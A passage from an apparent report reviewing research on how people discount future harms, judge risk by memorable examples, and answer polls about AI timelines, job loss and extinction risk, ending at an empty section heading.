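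Cropper and colleagues also asked people for their reasons. Of the Washington-area respondents who always chose to save lives now, 31% said technical progress would provide other ways to save people later, and 15% said the future was uncertain. Another 32% said one should live day by day, the only common answer that sounds like pure time preference. The first two groups disregarded part of the question, which stated how many people each programme would save. Much of the high rate therefore probably reflects what respondents believed about the future rather than how much they valued people in it.

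In *Measuring intergenerational time preference* (2003), Frederick asked 401 people to weigh present against future generations, using different versions of the question. Their apparent discount rates varied widely with the wording, and many versions showed no preference for the present generation. He argues that some wordings bring considerations such as uncertainty to mind and others suppress them.

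British evidence is similar. In *Do people favour policies that protect future generations?*, Graham and colleagues (2017) asked adults to choose among policies to save lives or prevent floods that divided the benefits differently between their own, their children's and their grandchildren's generations. Most chose a policy that gave later generations at least as much as their own. Only one in eight of the 10,000 people surveyed chose the life-saving policy that did most for their own generation, according to Cambridge University Press' *Does Society Want Policies That Benefit Future Generations?*. However, mentioning children and grandchildren may make people think of their own families, and they might give less weight to strangers living in 2120.

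### Strangers in the far future

In *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time*, Law and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effects of delay and uncertainty by stating both. They ran six studies with 5,095 Americans recruited online. In one, 489 people chose between a 50% chance of saving one person now and some other chance of saving one person in a future generation. On average, they valued a 50% chance now the same as a 58.4% chance of saving someone living 100 years from now, or a 65.5% chance of saving someone living 100,000 years from now.

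Dividing 50 by those percentages gives weights of 0.86 and 0.76. Cropper's median respondent gave a life in 100 years a weight of about 0.02. With the values in the example, none of the formulas produces such a small drop over such a long span. Even a rate of 1% would leave almost no weight after 100,000 years. These respondents seem to have lowered the weight modestly once for "a future generation" and then paid little attention to the date.

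Part of the gap arises because the researchers could calculate a point of indifference only for people who switched options exactly once as the odds improved, which for these figures was 154 of the 489. The average therefore excludes anyone who chose the present life every time, and such people may be the steepest discounters. The weight also depends on how the question is asked. When Law and colleagues fixed the future person's chance at 50% and varied the present person's, a 36.5% chance for the present person matched the 50% chance for someone 100 years in the future, which gives a weight of 0.73.

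Respondents also seem to have focused on the percentages and largely ignored the number of lives. When a further study raised the number of people the future option would save from one to ten, the average probability of success that respondents required fell only from 58.4% to 51.8%. Someone who multiplied lives by probability would have required about a tenth as much, or 6%. So although the study is good evidence that people care about the odds of success, it doesn't reliably measure how much they value a future life.

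Doubt may lower concern, or people who care little about the future may find reasons to doubt. In the largest study, 1,803 people read that experts were either 10% or 90% certain that present efforts could reduce future risks. Those who read 90% felt somewhat more obligation to future people and gave more support to laws protecting them, with effects (*d*) between 0.13 and 0.24 across four measures. A smaller version of the experiment had found no significant effect. In the last study, an argument for the importance of future people raised concern for them slightly, by 0.14, but did not change certainty. Law and colleagues take this as evidence that certainty drives concern and not the reverse. But such a small increase in concern could hardly have changed certainty much, even if concern does affect it. The experts' certainty was also about whether efforts would *work*, and a person can doubt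 that while being sure the danger is real.

### Feeling less for later suffering

Emotion may also play a part in discounting. In Coleman and DeSteno's *Intertemporal Empathy Decline* (2024), 399 people read about Mary, who breaks her ankle while jogging, either in the present year or 25 years later. Readers of the later version felt less distress for her (*d* = 0.23), though they did not expect her to be in significantly less pain. A second experiment, in which Mary had trouble breathing, had similar results. In both experiments, estimates of her pain were slightly lower for the later date, so a small difference in expected pain is still possible.

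The effect on behaviour was smaller. Coleman and DeSteno gave 2,448 people the chance to donate up to $20 to a clean-air charity, described as helping people either today or in 200 years. The average gift was $10.50 when the charity was said to help people today and $9.89 when it was said to help people in 200 years. The small gap is surprising, because it is hard to believe that a few dollars will relieve anyone's asthma in two centuries.

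In the final experiment, some participants spent 30 seconds imagining Mary's face and the sounds she was making, 200 years from now. They felt as much empathy as people who read about a present-day Mary. This suggests that distance weakens feeling because people picture later suffering less vividly, which again brings the explanation close to construal-level theory. However, nobody in the experiment imagined a present-day Mary in the same detail. Vivid imagining might raise empathy by a similar amount at any date, so it could offset the effect of distance even if less vivid imagining doesn't cause that effect.

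### Why rates for money mislead about disasters

Most published discount rates come from questions about receiving money. In *Discounting Future Green*, Hardisty and Weber (2009) used the hyperbolic formula to compare discount rates for money, air quality and health, and for gains and losses. For their second study, they recruited people in the American postcodes with the worst air and analysed answers from 118 of them. Participants chose, for example, between a 12-week illness starting now and a longer one starting in a year.

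The table gives the average *k* for each kind of outcome. The last two columns apply it to the forecast that moves from 20 years to 5. These columns are only an illustration because they extrapolate far beyond a one-year delay.

| Outcome | *k* | Weight at 20 years | Weight at 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining money | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Losing money | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Better air | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
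| Worse air | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Better health | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Worse health | −0.01 | 1.25 | 1.05 |

If people discount the disaster at the rate for gaining money, the new forecast would more than triple its weight. At the rate for losing money, the weight would rise by about three quarters. At the rate for worse health, it wouldn't rise at all, since a *k* of −0.01 is too close to zero to distinguish from no discounting. The strength of the nearness claim therefore depends on which row we think an AI disaster resembles.

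Whether an outcome was a gain or a loss affected discounting much more than whether it involved money or air, and Hardisty and Weber conclude that research on money should apply to environmental questions if researchers account for that difference. Gong, Krantz and Weber also found steeper discounting of gains than of losses when they compared China and the United States in *Why Chinese Discount Future Financial and Environmental Gains but not Losses More Than Americans*.

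One reason is that many people prefer to get a bad event over with. In the second study, 43% of participants gave later illness at least as much weight as immediate illness, but only 7% treated improvements in health this way. The economist George Loewenstein attributes this to dread. Waiting for something bad is unpleasant, and a longer wait is worse, which works against the usual wish to put trouble off.

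The preference probably does not extend to catastrophe. People who want to pay a fine or have a tooth out today look forward to being done with it, but nobody can look forward to a time after human extinction. Money also differs from catastrophe because it can earn interest, which a fifth of the participants in Hardisty and Weber's third study mentioned when thinking about money and none did when thinking about air. The outcomes in these studies were also small and temporary, such as $250 or three weeks of pollution. People discount large gains less than small ones, but *Temporal Discounting of Losses*, Hardisty's dissertation, reports that this pattern disappears or reverses for losses. So we cannot assume that people would discount a catastrophe less because it is bigger.

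Dread also affects people's choices differently from their answers about worry. In Loewenstein's model, how a person feels today depends partly on the discounted value of what lies ahead. A disaster 20 years off therefore causes more dread in total, spread over two decades, but a disaster 5 years off causes more dread today. Someone might prefer to have an unavoidable illness sooner rather than later, yet worry more about an illness that is coming soon. Survey questions about current worry measure only today's dread, so a shorter AI timeline could raise a person's answer even if they showed no discounting when choosing between illnesses.

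## Memory, experience and vivid events

People often worry more about a delayed harm even when no forecast has changed. Discounting does not explain this, since people who discount a delayed harm should worry more when forecasters bring its date closer. A driver who passes an overturned car may slow down for the next few miles because a crash has become easier to think of, although she has learned almost nothing new about how often cars crash.

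### Judging by what comes to mind

Tversky and Kahneman's *Availability* (1973) introduced the idea that people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall examples. A person estimating the divorce rate in her town, for instance, may rely on how easily she can think of divorces among her friends. This usually works, because common things tend to be easier to remember. It goes wrong when something other than frequency, such as fame or drama, makes examples easy to recall.

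In one of their experiments, people listened to a recording of 39 names, read at a rate of one every two seconds. Some recordings had 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men. Others had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. Afterwards, 99 people said whether they had heard more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other listeners wrote down all the names they could remember. On average, they recalled 12.3 of the 19 famous names but only 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones.

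Tversky and Kahneman suggest that seeing an overturned car by the road makes an accident seem more likely for a while, and that a film in which a malfunction starts a nuclear war does the same for such a war. They offered both as familiar experiences and did not test either. If they are right, an event can temporarily make a danger seem more likely even when it is weak evidence of that danger.

### Misjudged causes of death

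Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, looked for the same kind of error in judgments about real dangers. They showed 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, pairs drawn from 41 causes of death and asked which cause in each pair killed more people. Strokes killed 85% more Americans than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes.

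In another experiment, students learned that about 50,000 Americans a year died in motor vehicle accidents and then estimated the deaths from the other 40 causes. The table gives average estimates from 39 students for seven of these causes, using geometric means to limit the influence of extreme answers. The last column shows each estimate divided by the number these students typically gave for causes about as frequent.

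| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate | Estimate ÷ typical estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 1.82 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 1.77 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 0.65 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 2.10 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 1.42 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.34 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 0.54 |

The students overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, whether or not the cause was dramatic. Their average estimate for smallpox was 88 deaths a year, though it had killed nobody in the United States since 1949. They also gave higher estimates for dramatic causes than for undramatic ones of similar frequency. Their estimate for homicide was less than half the true figure, but twice their estimates for equally common causes.

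Only the second error looks like an effect of availability, and Lichtenstein and colleagues thought newspapers might be partly responsible. They examined a local paper for alternate months of one year. Homicides were 23% less common than suicides, but the paper reported them 9.6 times as often and gave them 15 times the space. People could not correct for these biases even when the researchers described the biases and asked them to.

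This became one of the best-known findings about how people see risk, but it has not replicated well. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, searched 816 articles and found two later studies that had measured both media coverage and people's estimates for the same causes of death, one German (45 participants) and one Swiss (85 participants). He co-wrote both. The media gave too much attention to dramatic deaths in all three countries, but people overestimated dramatic deaths relative to quiet ones only in the American data. Across the three studies, the data were about seven times more likely if drama made no difference to people's estimates than if it did.

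In every study, the number of deaths of each kind that people could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances predicted the estimates. Pachur concludes that people use the examples they remember but trust some more than others. They seem to realise that a murder on the news is weak evidence of how common murder is.

This matters for AI because most people know about its dangers only from the news and fiction. If they discount examples from these sources, a widely reported accident may change their estimates less than a colleague losing his job. But Pachur's result concerns the ranking of 41 familiar causes of death, about which people have plenty of other knowledge. He also points out that media coverage could still affect how much people worry, even if it does not affect their frequency estimates.

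### Ease of recall and the number of examples

The experiment with famous names left open how people reached their answers. They may have gone by how easily the famous names came to mind, as Tversky and Kahneman believed, or they may have remembered more of the famous names and gone by the number. *Ease of Retrieval as Information* (Schwarz, Bless and colleagues, 1990) reports an experiment designed so that ease and number would lead to opposite answers.

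In one experiment, 40 students described either 6 or 12 occasions on which they had behaved assertively, or unassertively, and then rated their own assertiveness out of 10. Most people can easily think of 6 such occasions but struggle to reach 12. Students who described 12 assertive acts rated themselves 5.2, compared with 6.3 for those who described only 6, even though they had recalled more evidence of being assertive. They apparently reasoned that they could not be very assertive if examples were so hard to find. Unassertive acts had the opposite effect, with students who described 12 rating themselves more assertive than those who described 6. The result fell just short of statistical significance, but a second experiment with 158 students found the same pattern at a significant level.

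Hundreds of studies followed. In *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) combined 263 of them and found an average correlation of 0.25 (a *d* of about 0.5) in experiments that used the original design. Their main corrections for unpublished failures reduced the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.19. When researchers had also asked people how easy the task felt, that feeling accounted for only a third to a half of the effect.

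In *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), published on his site Replication Index, Schimmack argues that even the corrected figure is far too high. He had made a similar case against construal-level theory. Seven of the results in the meta-analysis came from groups of fewer than ten people, and they strongly affected the correction. When he gave larger samples more weight, the estimated correlation fell to 0.006. In his own set of 128 published tests, 83% were significant, but he estimated that only about 8% would have been if researchers had published everything.

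The strongest evidence for his view comes from direct attempts to repeat the assertiveness experiment. One found no effect in a nationally representative sample of 1,323 Americans, which should easily have been large enough to detect a correlation of 0.16. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer also failed to reproduce the effect in *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context*, part of their research on witnesses' confidence.

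So the feeling of ease probably has little effect on most judgments. The availability account of risk can still hold, because it does not depend on that feeling. A serious accident gives people an example they did not have before, and they may worry more because of the example itself, however easily it comes to mind. But researchers can no longer cite the assertiveness studies as proof that availability works as Tversky and Kahneman described.

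### Learning from description and from experience

People can learn about a rare danger by reading its probability or through their own experience. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, call the resulting choices decisions from description and decisions from experience. A patient who reads the leaflet in a box of pills is deciding from description, while someone who has never backed up her computer because it has never failed is deciding from experience.

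People can make opposite choices depending on whether they have only read the odds or have also seen the results. In one experiment, people chose repeatedly between losing 1 point for certain and taking a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. The average loss was 1 point per round for both options. At first, when they had only read the odds, most people preferred the certain loss, which suggests that they gave the rare large loss a lot of weight. Within five rounds of seeing the results, they preferred the gamble.

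Chance explains part of this. The probability of getting through five rounds without the large loss is 0.95^5, or 77%, so most people had never seen it happen. The same is true of natural disasters. Suppose a river has a 1% chance of flooding a street each year, and residents judge the risk only by their last ten years there. About 90% of such streets (0.99^10) will have had no flood, and their residents will think the risk is zero. On a street with one flood, residents will put the risk at 10%, ten times too high. The average estimate over many streets is correct, even though the residents of almost every street are wrong.

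Psychologists disagree about whether sampling error fully explains why people underweight rare events when they learn from experience. People who haven't seen a rare event may be reasoning sensibly from a small sample. But Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people give a rare event too little weight even when their experience represents it fairly. Both explanations predict that the public will worry too little before a disaster, but they differ on what happens afterwards. If the only problem is a small sample, one disaster should correct or overcorrect it. If people also underweight rare events they have seen, complacency should return sooner.

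### A danger with no examples

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested in a 2008 chapter on cognitive biases and global risks that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction because humanity has never experienced it. He compared this to how people prepare for floods. They tend to guard against floods of the size they remember, and where dams prevent small floods, they take fewer precautions against the large one that eventually comes.

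Tversky and Kahneman quote a 1962 study by the geographer Robert Kates, who wrote that people on flood plains "appear to be very much prisoners of their experience". They seemed not to worry about losses greater than those from the worst recent flood. On this view, a small AI accident could mislead people into expecting later accidents to be about as bad.

A danger without examples can still seem likely. Tversky and Kahneman thought that when people see an event as unique, they try to imagine a story that leads to it from the present. The event seems nearly impossible if no plausible story comes to mind, and probable if a compelling one does. Machines that turn on their makers are a familiar subject of films and novels, so many people can easily tell such a story about AI. An engineered virus or a collapse of the world's food supply may be harder to picture.

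Availability therefore does not clearly predict low concern about AI. People have no real AI catastrophe to remember, but they can recall many fictional ones and, since the incidents of 2026, some real cases of AI systems causing harm on a smaller scale. The effect of the films depends on whether people treat them as evidence. Pachur's results suggest that people often set such examples aside, at least when estimating how common something is.

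The theory makes a firmer prediction about how concern changes. If concern is low because people have no real examples, the first serious accident should raise it a lot by providing one, and a tenth accident of the same kind should add much less.

### What happened after floods and after Fukushima

Flood insurance is a good test of this prediction because buying it costs money, so a purchase shows more about how people weigh the risk than a survey answer does. In a 2014 study of American communities hit by large floods, the economist Justin Gallagher found that the number of flood insurance policies rose by about 9% after a flood. It then fell steadily and was back to its old level after roughly nine years, although another flood was as likely in the ninth year as in the first.

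Gallagher also looked at communities that had stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one. Policies rose by about a third as much as in the flooded community. People in the dry communities had seen the flood on local news and may have known someone whose house was under water. Hearing about a disaster seems to have some of the effect of living through it.

The decline could have causes other than fading memory. Some people who remember the flood move away, and others may drop their policies after paying for several years without a flood. Gallagher found that the pattern best fitted a model in which people learn sensibly from floods but forget earlier ones, or never knew about them. This explanation resembles availability, but it does not require people to overreact at first. Most American households had no flood insurance, so a sudden rise in coverage may have brought them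 closer to the right level of caution.

The accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan in March 2011 is a closer comparison to AI, since it involved a technology that people already argued about. Within weeks, the polling network WIN-Gallup International surveyed people in 47 countries and found that support for nuclear power had fallen from 57% to 49% overall, and from 62% to 39% in Japan. In Germany, where most people already opposed it, support fell from 34% to 26%. The "before" figures are less reliable because the pollsters asked people after the accident to recall their earlier views, and people who have just changed their minds may misremember what they used to think.

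The fall also lasted longer in some countries than in others. In Britain, support for building new reactors recovered within about a year. In Japan, polls by the newspaper Asahi Shimbun found that more people opposed restarting the country's reactors than supported it until 2023, when 51% approved. By then energy prices had risen sharply after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so fading memory was probably not the only reason approval rose. The accident was also harder to forget in Japan, where tens of thousands of people had left their homes and each proposal to restart a reactor put Fukushima back in the news.

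Distance predicts part of this pattern too. Opinion moved more in Japan, where the accident was near, than in Germany and Britain, where it was far away. However, people in Japan, unlike Germans, had also learned that their own regulators had failed to prevent a meltdown. Neither memory nor distance explains the political response. Germany decided within months to close all its reactors, although support for nuclear power had fallen there by about as much as it had worldwide.

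The effect of a vivid event appears to differ greatly between these two records. The number of insurance policies rose by 9%, while Japanese support fell by 23 percentage points. The measures are not comparable, but we expect opinions to change more than purchases, because people can change an opinion without spending money.

### Dread and talk

An accident leaves people with feelings as well as memories. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies on qualities such as how new each risk was, whether people took it voluntarily and how much they dreaded it. Fox-Glassman and Weber revisited these qualities in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016). Research in this tradition found that the expected number of deaths explains only part of how risky a technology seems to the public. The standard example is nuclear power, which ordinary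 people rated among the greatest risks on the list, while experts thought it much less dangerous. Slovic's later work treats dread as a combination of several qualities, including a lack of control and the potential to kill many people at once, both of which an AI catastrophe would have.

In 2001, Loewenstein and colleagues argued that people often react to a risk with feelings that don't match their considered estimate of it. Fear depends strongly on how vivid an outcome is and only weakly on how probable it is, so someone can be terrified of flying while correctly believing that planes are safe. This would explain how a person might become more concerned about AI after a frightening incident without changing her estimate of the probability of harm.

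Dread may affect estimates of likelihood indirectly. Tversky and Kahneman noted that people keep thinking about outcomes they badly want or fear, such as winning a lottery or dying in a plane crash. Repeated thought makes these outcomes come to mind more easily, so they seem more likely. Lichtenstein and colleagues found some support for a link between catastrophe and overestimation. The causes of death that students overestimated most, relative to the trend, included floods and tornadoes, which kill many people at once.

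People judge a risk partly by how easily they can recall examples of it, and this can spread alarm through a population. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described this process in 1999 as an availability cascade. It begins when an event or a campaigner brings a danger to public attention. People who know little about the danger hear others express alarm and assume they have good reason. Some who are not convinced keep quiet because they do not want to seem ignorant or heartless. Newspapers then report the growing concern, which gives everyone more examples to remember, and more people become alarmed.

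A cascade can raise concern far beyond what the original event would justify and keep the memory fresh for longer. It can also reduce concern, if people hear mostly confident reassurance and those with doubts keep them to themselves. Because each person relies partly on what others say, the number of people who express concern is a poor guide to how many have independent reasons for it. A cascade can also split along political lines, with concern building in one group and fading in another, which would fit the divergence between liberals and conservatives in YouGov's polls.

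### How to tell memory from discounting

The blackout forecast for 2060 shows where availability and discounting predict different reactions. Suppose that next month an AI system shuts down a hospital's computers for a day and several patients die. Experts study the accident and do not change the blackout's forecast date or probability. Someone who only discounts later harms has no reason to worry more about the blackout, because nothing in the formula has changed. According to the availability account, her concern should jump, then fade over the following months or years as she thinks about the accident less often.

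After an accident involving AI at a hospital, many people will conclude that AI is more dangerous than they had thought. Even someone who discounts future harms should worry more if she now thinks them more likely. Pollsters would therefore need to ask the same people, before and after the accident, when they expect the harm, how likely they think it is and how worried they are. If worry rose but the first two answers did not change, that would count against discounting as the full explanation.

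The fading of concern is harder to interpret than the initial jump. People might have forgotten the accident, or they might feel safer now that the hospital has fixed its computers. To find out which, researchers could remind a random half of the respondents about the accident a year later, without giving them any new information. The reminder should bring back much of the concern if people had forgotten, but make little difference if they had been reassured.

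## How near people think AI and its harms are

Construal-level theory, discounting and availability help explain attitudes to AI only if people see its harms as remote, which is the first step of the nearness claim. Pollsters have measured how remote the harms seem in time, social distance and likelihood. Their questions cover whole countries, so they add little to what the evidence on data centres shows about distance in space.

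### The dates people give

In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) asked 1,026 Swedish adults whether AI would lead to each of six developments and, if so, when. They invited a random sample of the population between June and October 2024, and about a quarter took part.

| Development | Within 10 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57.3% | 25.3% | 17.4% |
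| Major increase in unemployment | 27.8% | 13.1% | 59.1% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 27.8% | 10.9% | 61.3% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 20.2% | 20.1% | 59.7% |
| AI doing all jobs as well as humans | 13.1% | 15.2% | 71.6% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 9.5% | 24.5% | 66.1% |

About two thirds of the people who expected mass unemployment thought it would come within ten years. Of those who expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, only 28% thought they would come within ten years, and nearly a third said it would take more than 20.

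However, most respondents did not expect such machines at all. For them the danger is distant in likelihood rather than in time, so hearing that experts had moved a forecast from 2060 to 2030 would not make it feel closer unless it also changed their minds about whether it would happen. The table probably overstates how many people rule the danger out, because respondents had to choose between "will" and "will not". Someone who put the chance at one in three would probably have chosen "will not" and been counted under "never".

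The question about all jobs comes closest to asking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. Fors Connolly and colleagues say that 12% expected AI to equal humans at every job within ten years, although the rows of their table add up to 13.1%. More people expected AI to escape human control, which is consistent because a machine could be dangerous without being able to lay bricks or cut hair. AI researchers' answers also depend on whether the question is about tasks or jobs. In a 2023 survey that Fors Connolly and colleagues cite, researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but gave the same odds of every occupation being automatable only by 2116.

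Americans gave much earlier dates in a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation. The median respondent expected AGI in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. Even among the Swedes who expected AI to do all jobs, the median answer was 11 to 15 years, so Sweden's many sceptics do not account for the difference. A likelier reason is that the institute did not define its terms, and some respondents may have thought that a chatbot able to discuss any subject was already nearly "general".

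When a milestone is precisely defined, the public expects AI to reach it later than specialists do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), respondents estimated when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2037 for members of the public, 2030 for AI experts and 2028 for superforecasters, who have unusually accurate forecasting records. The public's median forecast was that AI would manage three-hour tasks by the end of 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model passed that mark on May 8, before the survey closed.

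### Ten years from now

People may give late dates because they expect AI to improve slowly. From March 31 to April 2, YouGov asked 1,099 US adult citizens to compare AI with people who do various things professionally, first as AI is now and then as they expect it to be in a decade (*Survey*, 2026). The table gives the results for six of the 22 abilities.

| Ability | Much better now | Much better in a decade | Much or somewhat better now | Much or somewhat better in a decade |
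|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 19% | 21% | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 12% | 14% | 34% | 37% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 5% | 10% | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 5% | 8% | 14% | 22% |
| Performing surgery | 4% | 6% | 14% | 21% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 2% | 4% | 10% | 13% |

Across all 22 abilities, the share choosing "much better" rose by less than three percentage points on average. Each person rated only 15 of the abilities, so a two-point change for a single ability could be chance, but clearly few people expect a transformation. Respondents expect the most progress in areas such as diagnosis, driving and surgery, and almost none in software or translation, where AI has already advanced furthest.

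Some of this apparent caution may come from the survey's format, because bored respondents might repeat their first set of answers when given two long, nearly identical lists. Others may believe that machines could never become better comedians or judges than people, however much AI progresses. Yet 54% of the same sample said that AI was already more intelligent than people or was at least somewhat likely to become so "eventually". Many of them evidently do not expect that intelligence to make AI better than professionals at most work by 2036.

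Rapid progress should surprise people who expect the next decade to look much like the present. In March 2026, a slight majority of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI was developing faster than they had expected. But this surprise may not lead people to change their forecasts. Over the nine months to spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040, while the public's estimates hardly moved.

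### Other people's jobs

In YouGov's spring survey, 46% expected AI to have a negative effect on society, but only 28% expected a negative effect on their own lives. The share expecting a positive effect was 31% on both questions. The gap arose because more people chose "neither positive nor negative" or said they were not sure when asked about their own lives. Respondents also expected AI to affect society more than it affected them, with 61% saying it would affect society a lot and 19% saying the same of their own lives.

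The answers about work follow a similar pattern. Sixty-four percent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States, while 41% of employed people expected fewer jobs in their own industry. Only 36% of employed people were at least somewhat concerned about losing their own job or having their hours or pay cut.

These answers could all be correct. If AI eliminated one job in twenty, people who predicted fewer jobs nationally would be right, and 95% of workers would also be right to expect to keep theirs. To find out whether people underrate their own risk, a pollster has to ask them to compare their own job with other people's.

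YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30* reports a June 2026 survey in which 49% of workers said AI definitely could not do their job as well as they could, but only 23% said it definitely could not do most other people's jobs as well. Including those who answered "probably could not", the figures are 70% and 56%. If the 70% are right about their own jobs, AI cannot match people at most jobs, and far more than 56% of workers should have said so. Some workers must therefore be too confident about their own jobs or too pessimistic about other people's.

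People may think other people's jobs are easier to automate than their own partly because they know less about them. A bookkeeper knows that she has to sort out clients' disorganized receipts and talk them out of improper claims, but she may picture a paralegal's job only as reading documents, which sounds easy to automate. Construal-level theory would predict such a difference, but so would familiarity, and the multilab replication found no good evidence that social distance makes people think more abstractly.

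Social distance does not seem to stop people from being concerned. In the spring survey, 76% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI replacing human jobs, about twice the share of workers who were concerned about their own job or pay. If people cared only about harms close to themselves, this gap would be much smaller, though we would still expect some gap because the general question covers a worker's own job along with everyone else's.

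Workers also don't see job loss as especially remote. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* that the average American worker put the chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. This expectation goes well beyond most people's experience so far. In YouGov's spring survey, only 2% of adults said they had lost a job, hours or pay to AI, and 74% said this had not happened to them or anyone they knew.

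### Likely, but rarely a priority

Extinction seems more remote to people than unemployment, partly because they think it would come later. In an April 2023 Rethink Priorities poll, 9% of US adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years.

In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026, 27% called extinction from AI likely and 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of voters did the first but not the second, which leaves about 2% who did both. Among voters who thought extinction likely, roughly 7% named AI as a top issue, compared with between 5% and 6% of everyone else. Rounding could account for the whole difference, so thinking extinction likely seems to have had almost no effect on whether a voter chose AI as a priority.

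Jain thinks the danger is still theoretical to voters. As evidence, the magazine cites the finding that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering or manufacturing, which it describes as the two most exposed to AI. This is weak evidence, because machines were replacing factory workers long before modern AI, and few of the voters who made an exception for software can be programmers.

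Another possibility is that many of the 27% had barely thought about extinction until a pollster raised it. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Only 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. When YouGov offered a list of possible causes in 2023, about 17% chose AI. By contrast, more people named climate change unprompted than chose it from YouGov's list. Perhaps extinction by AI seems plausible to people once someone suggests it but does not often occur to them, even if they know the story well from films. Some people may also have thought of AI and left it out for fear of looking silly.

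Rethink Priorities studied people's reasons directly in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. The statement, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Of 1,101 Americans recruited online in 2023, 342 disagreed with it and explained why. They could give more than one reason. The most common, given by 36%, was that other problems mattered more. Another 23% did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 22% said AI was not yet a threat.

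Respondents who said "not yet" had very different lengths of time in mind. One saw no threat of extinction within the next century, while another thought AI might reach a worrying level in a few years. A third pointed out that Apple's Siri could not even take dictation reliably. Rethink Priorities found it striking that many people treated AI's present limits as enough reason not to be concerned now. That conclusion follows only if AI will not become dangerous soon, or if people will have time to respond once it does, and few respondents argued for either. Their reasoning resembles present bias, since it treats a danger three years away much like one eighty years away.

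The themes "other priorities" and "not yet" often overlapped, because people described climate change or war as more immediate. About half of those who disagreed mentioned at least one of these themes, or roughly 15% of everyone surveyed. So at most a modest minority of the public would give remoteness in time as their reason. However, the sample was not representative, and people are often wrong about why they hold an opinion. The wording of the statement also invited respondents to compare AI with nuclear war.

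### Do people who expect AI sooner worry more?

If people worry more about risks that seem nearer, those who expect powerful AI sooner should be more worried about it. The surveys allow only indirect comparisons because neither covered both worry and when powerful AI would arrive. Fors Connolly and colleagues asked Swedes for dates, and Rethink Priorities asked Americans about worry.

Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that 72% of Americans worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. The strongest predictor of worry was expecting AI to do more harm than good. Thinking that AI might cause extinction within 50 years was a weaker predictor. Thinking that AI would surpass human intelligence was the weakest of the three, so people can expect very powerful AI without worrying about it.

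AI experts and superforecasters expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks seven to nine years earlier than the public did, but they were also more optimistic. In the same survey, 58% of experts and 70% of superforecasters predicted that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. These groups differ from the public in many other ways, and some of the experts make their living from AI, so we cannot conclude that expecting AI sooner made them more hopeful.

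The Swedish answers suggest why short timelines and worry need not go together. Among people who gave dates, those who expected uncontrollable superintelligence sooner also tended to expect mass unemployment (a correlation of 0.51), higher living standards (0.53) and medical breakthroughs (0.42) sooner. A short timeline seems to reflect a general belief that AI is moving fast, which could excite some people and frighten others.

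Survey questions that combine timing and worry cannot establish how near people think AI is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) compares how much AI experts agree that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" with their other beliefs. An expert might disagree with that statement because she expects AGI soon, or because she expects it in 2080 and thinks people should start worrying now.

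If a survey found that people with shorter timelines worried more, the worry might have caused the shorter timelines. Someone who is frightened of AI may read more about it and come across the most alarming forecasts, or may find the danger easier to picture and so judge it closer. Someone who would rather not think about it may decide that it is a long way off. A third factor could also produce the correlation. For instance, losing work to a chatbot could make a translator both more worried and more impressed by the pace of progress. If enthusiasts tend to have the shortest timelines, their lower levels of worry could hide a real effect of nearness on everyone else.

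Researchers can avoid these problems by choosing at random which forecast each person reads. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang did this in an experiment described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, and found that forecasts with earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs.

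## Experiments that make a risk seem nearer

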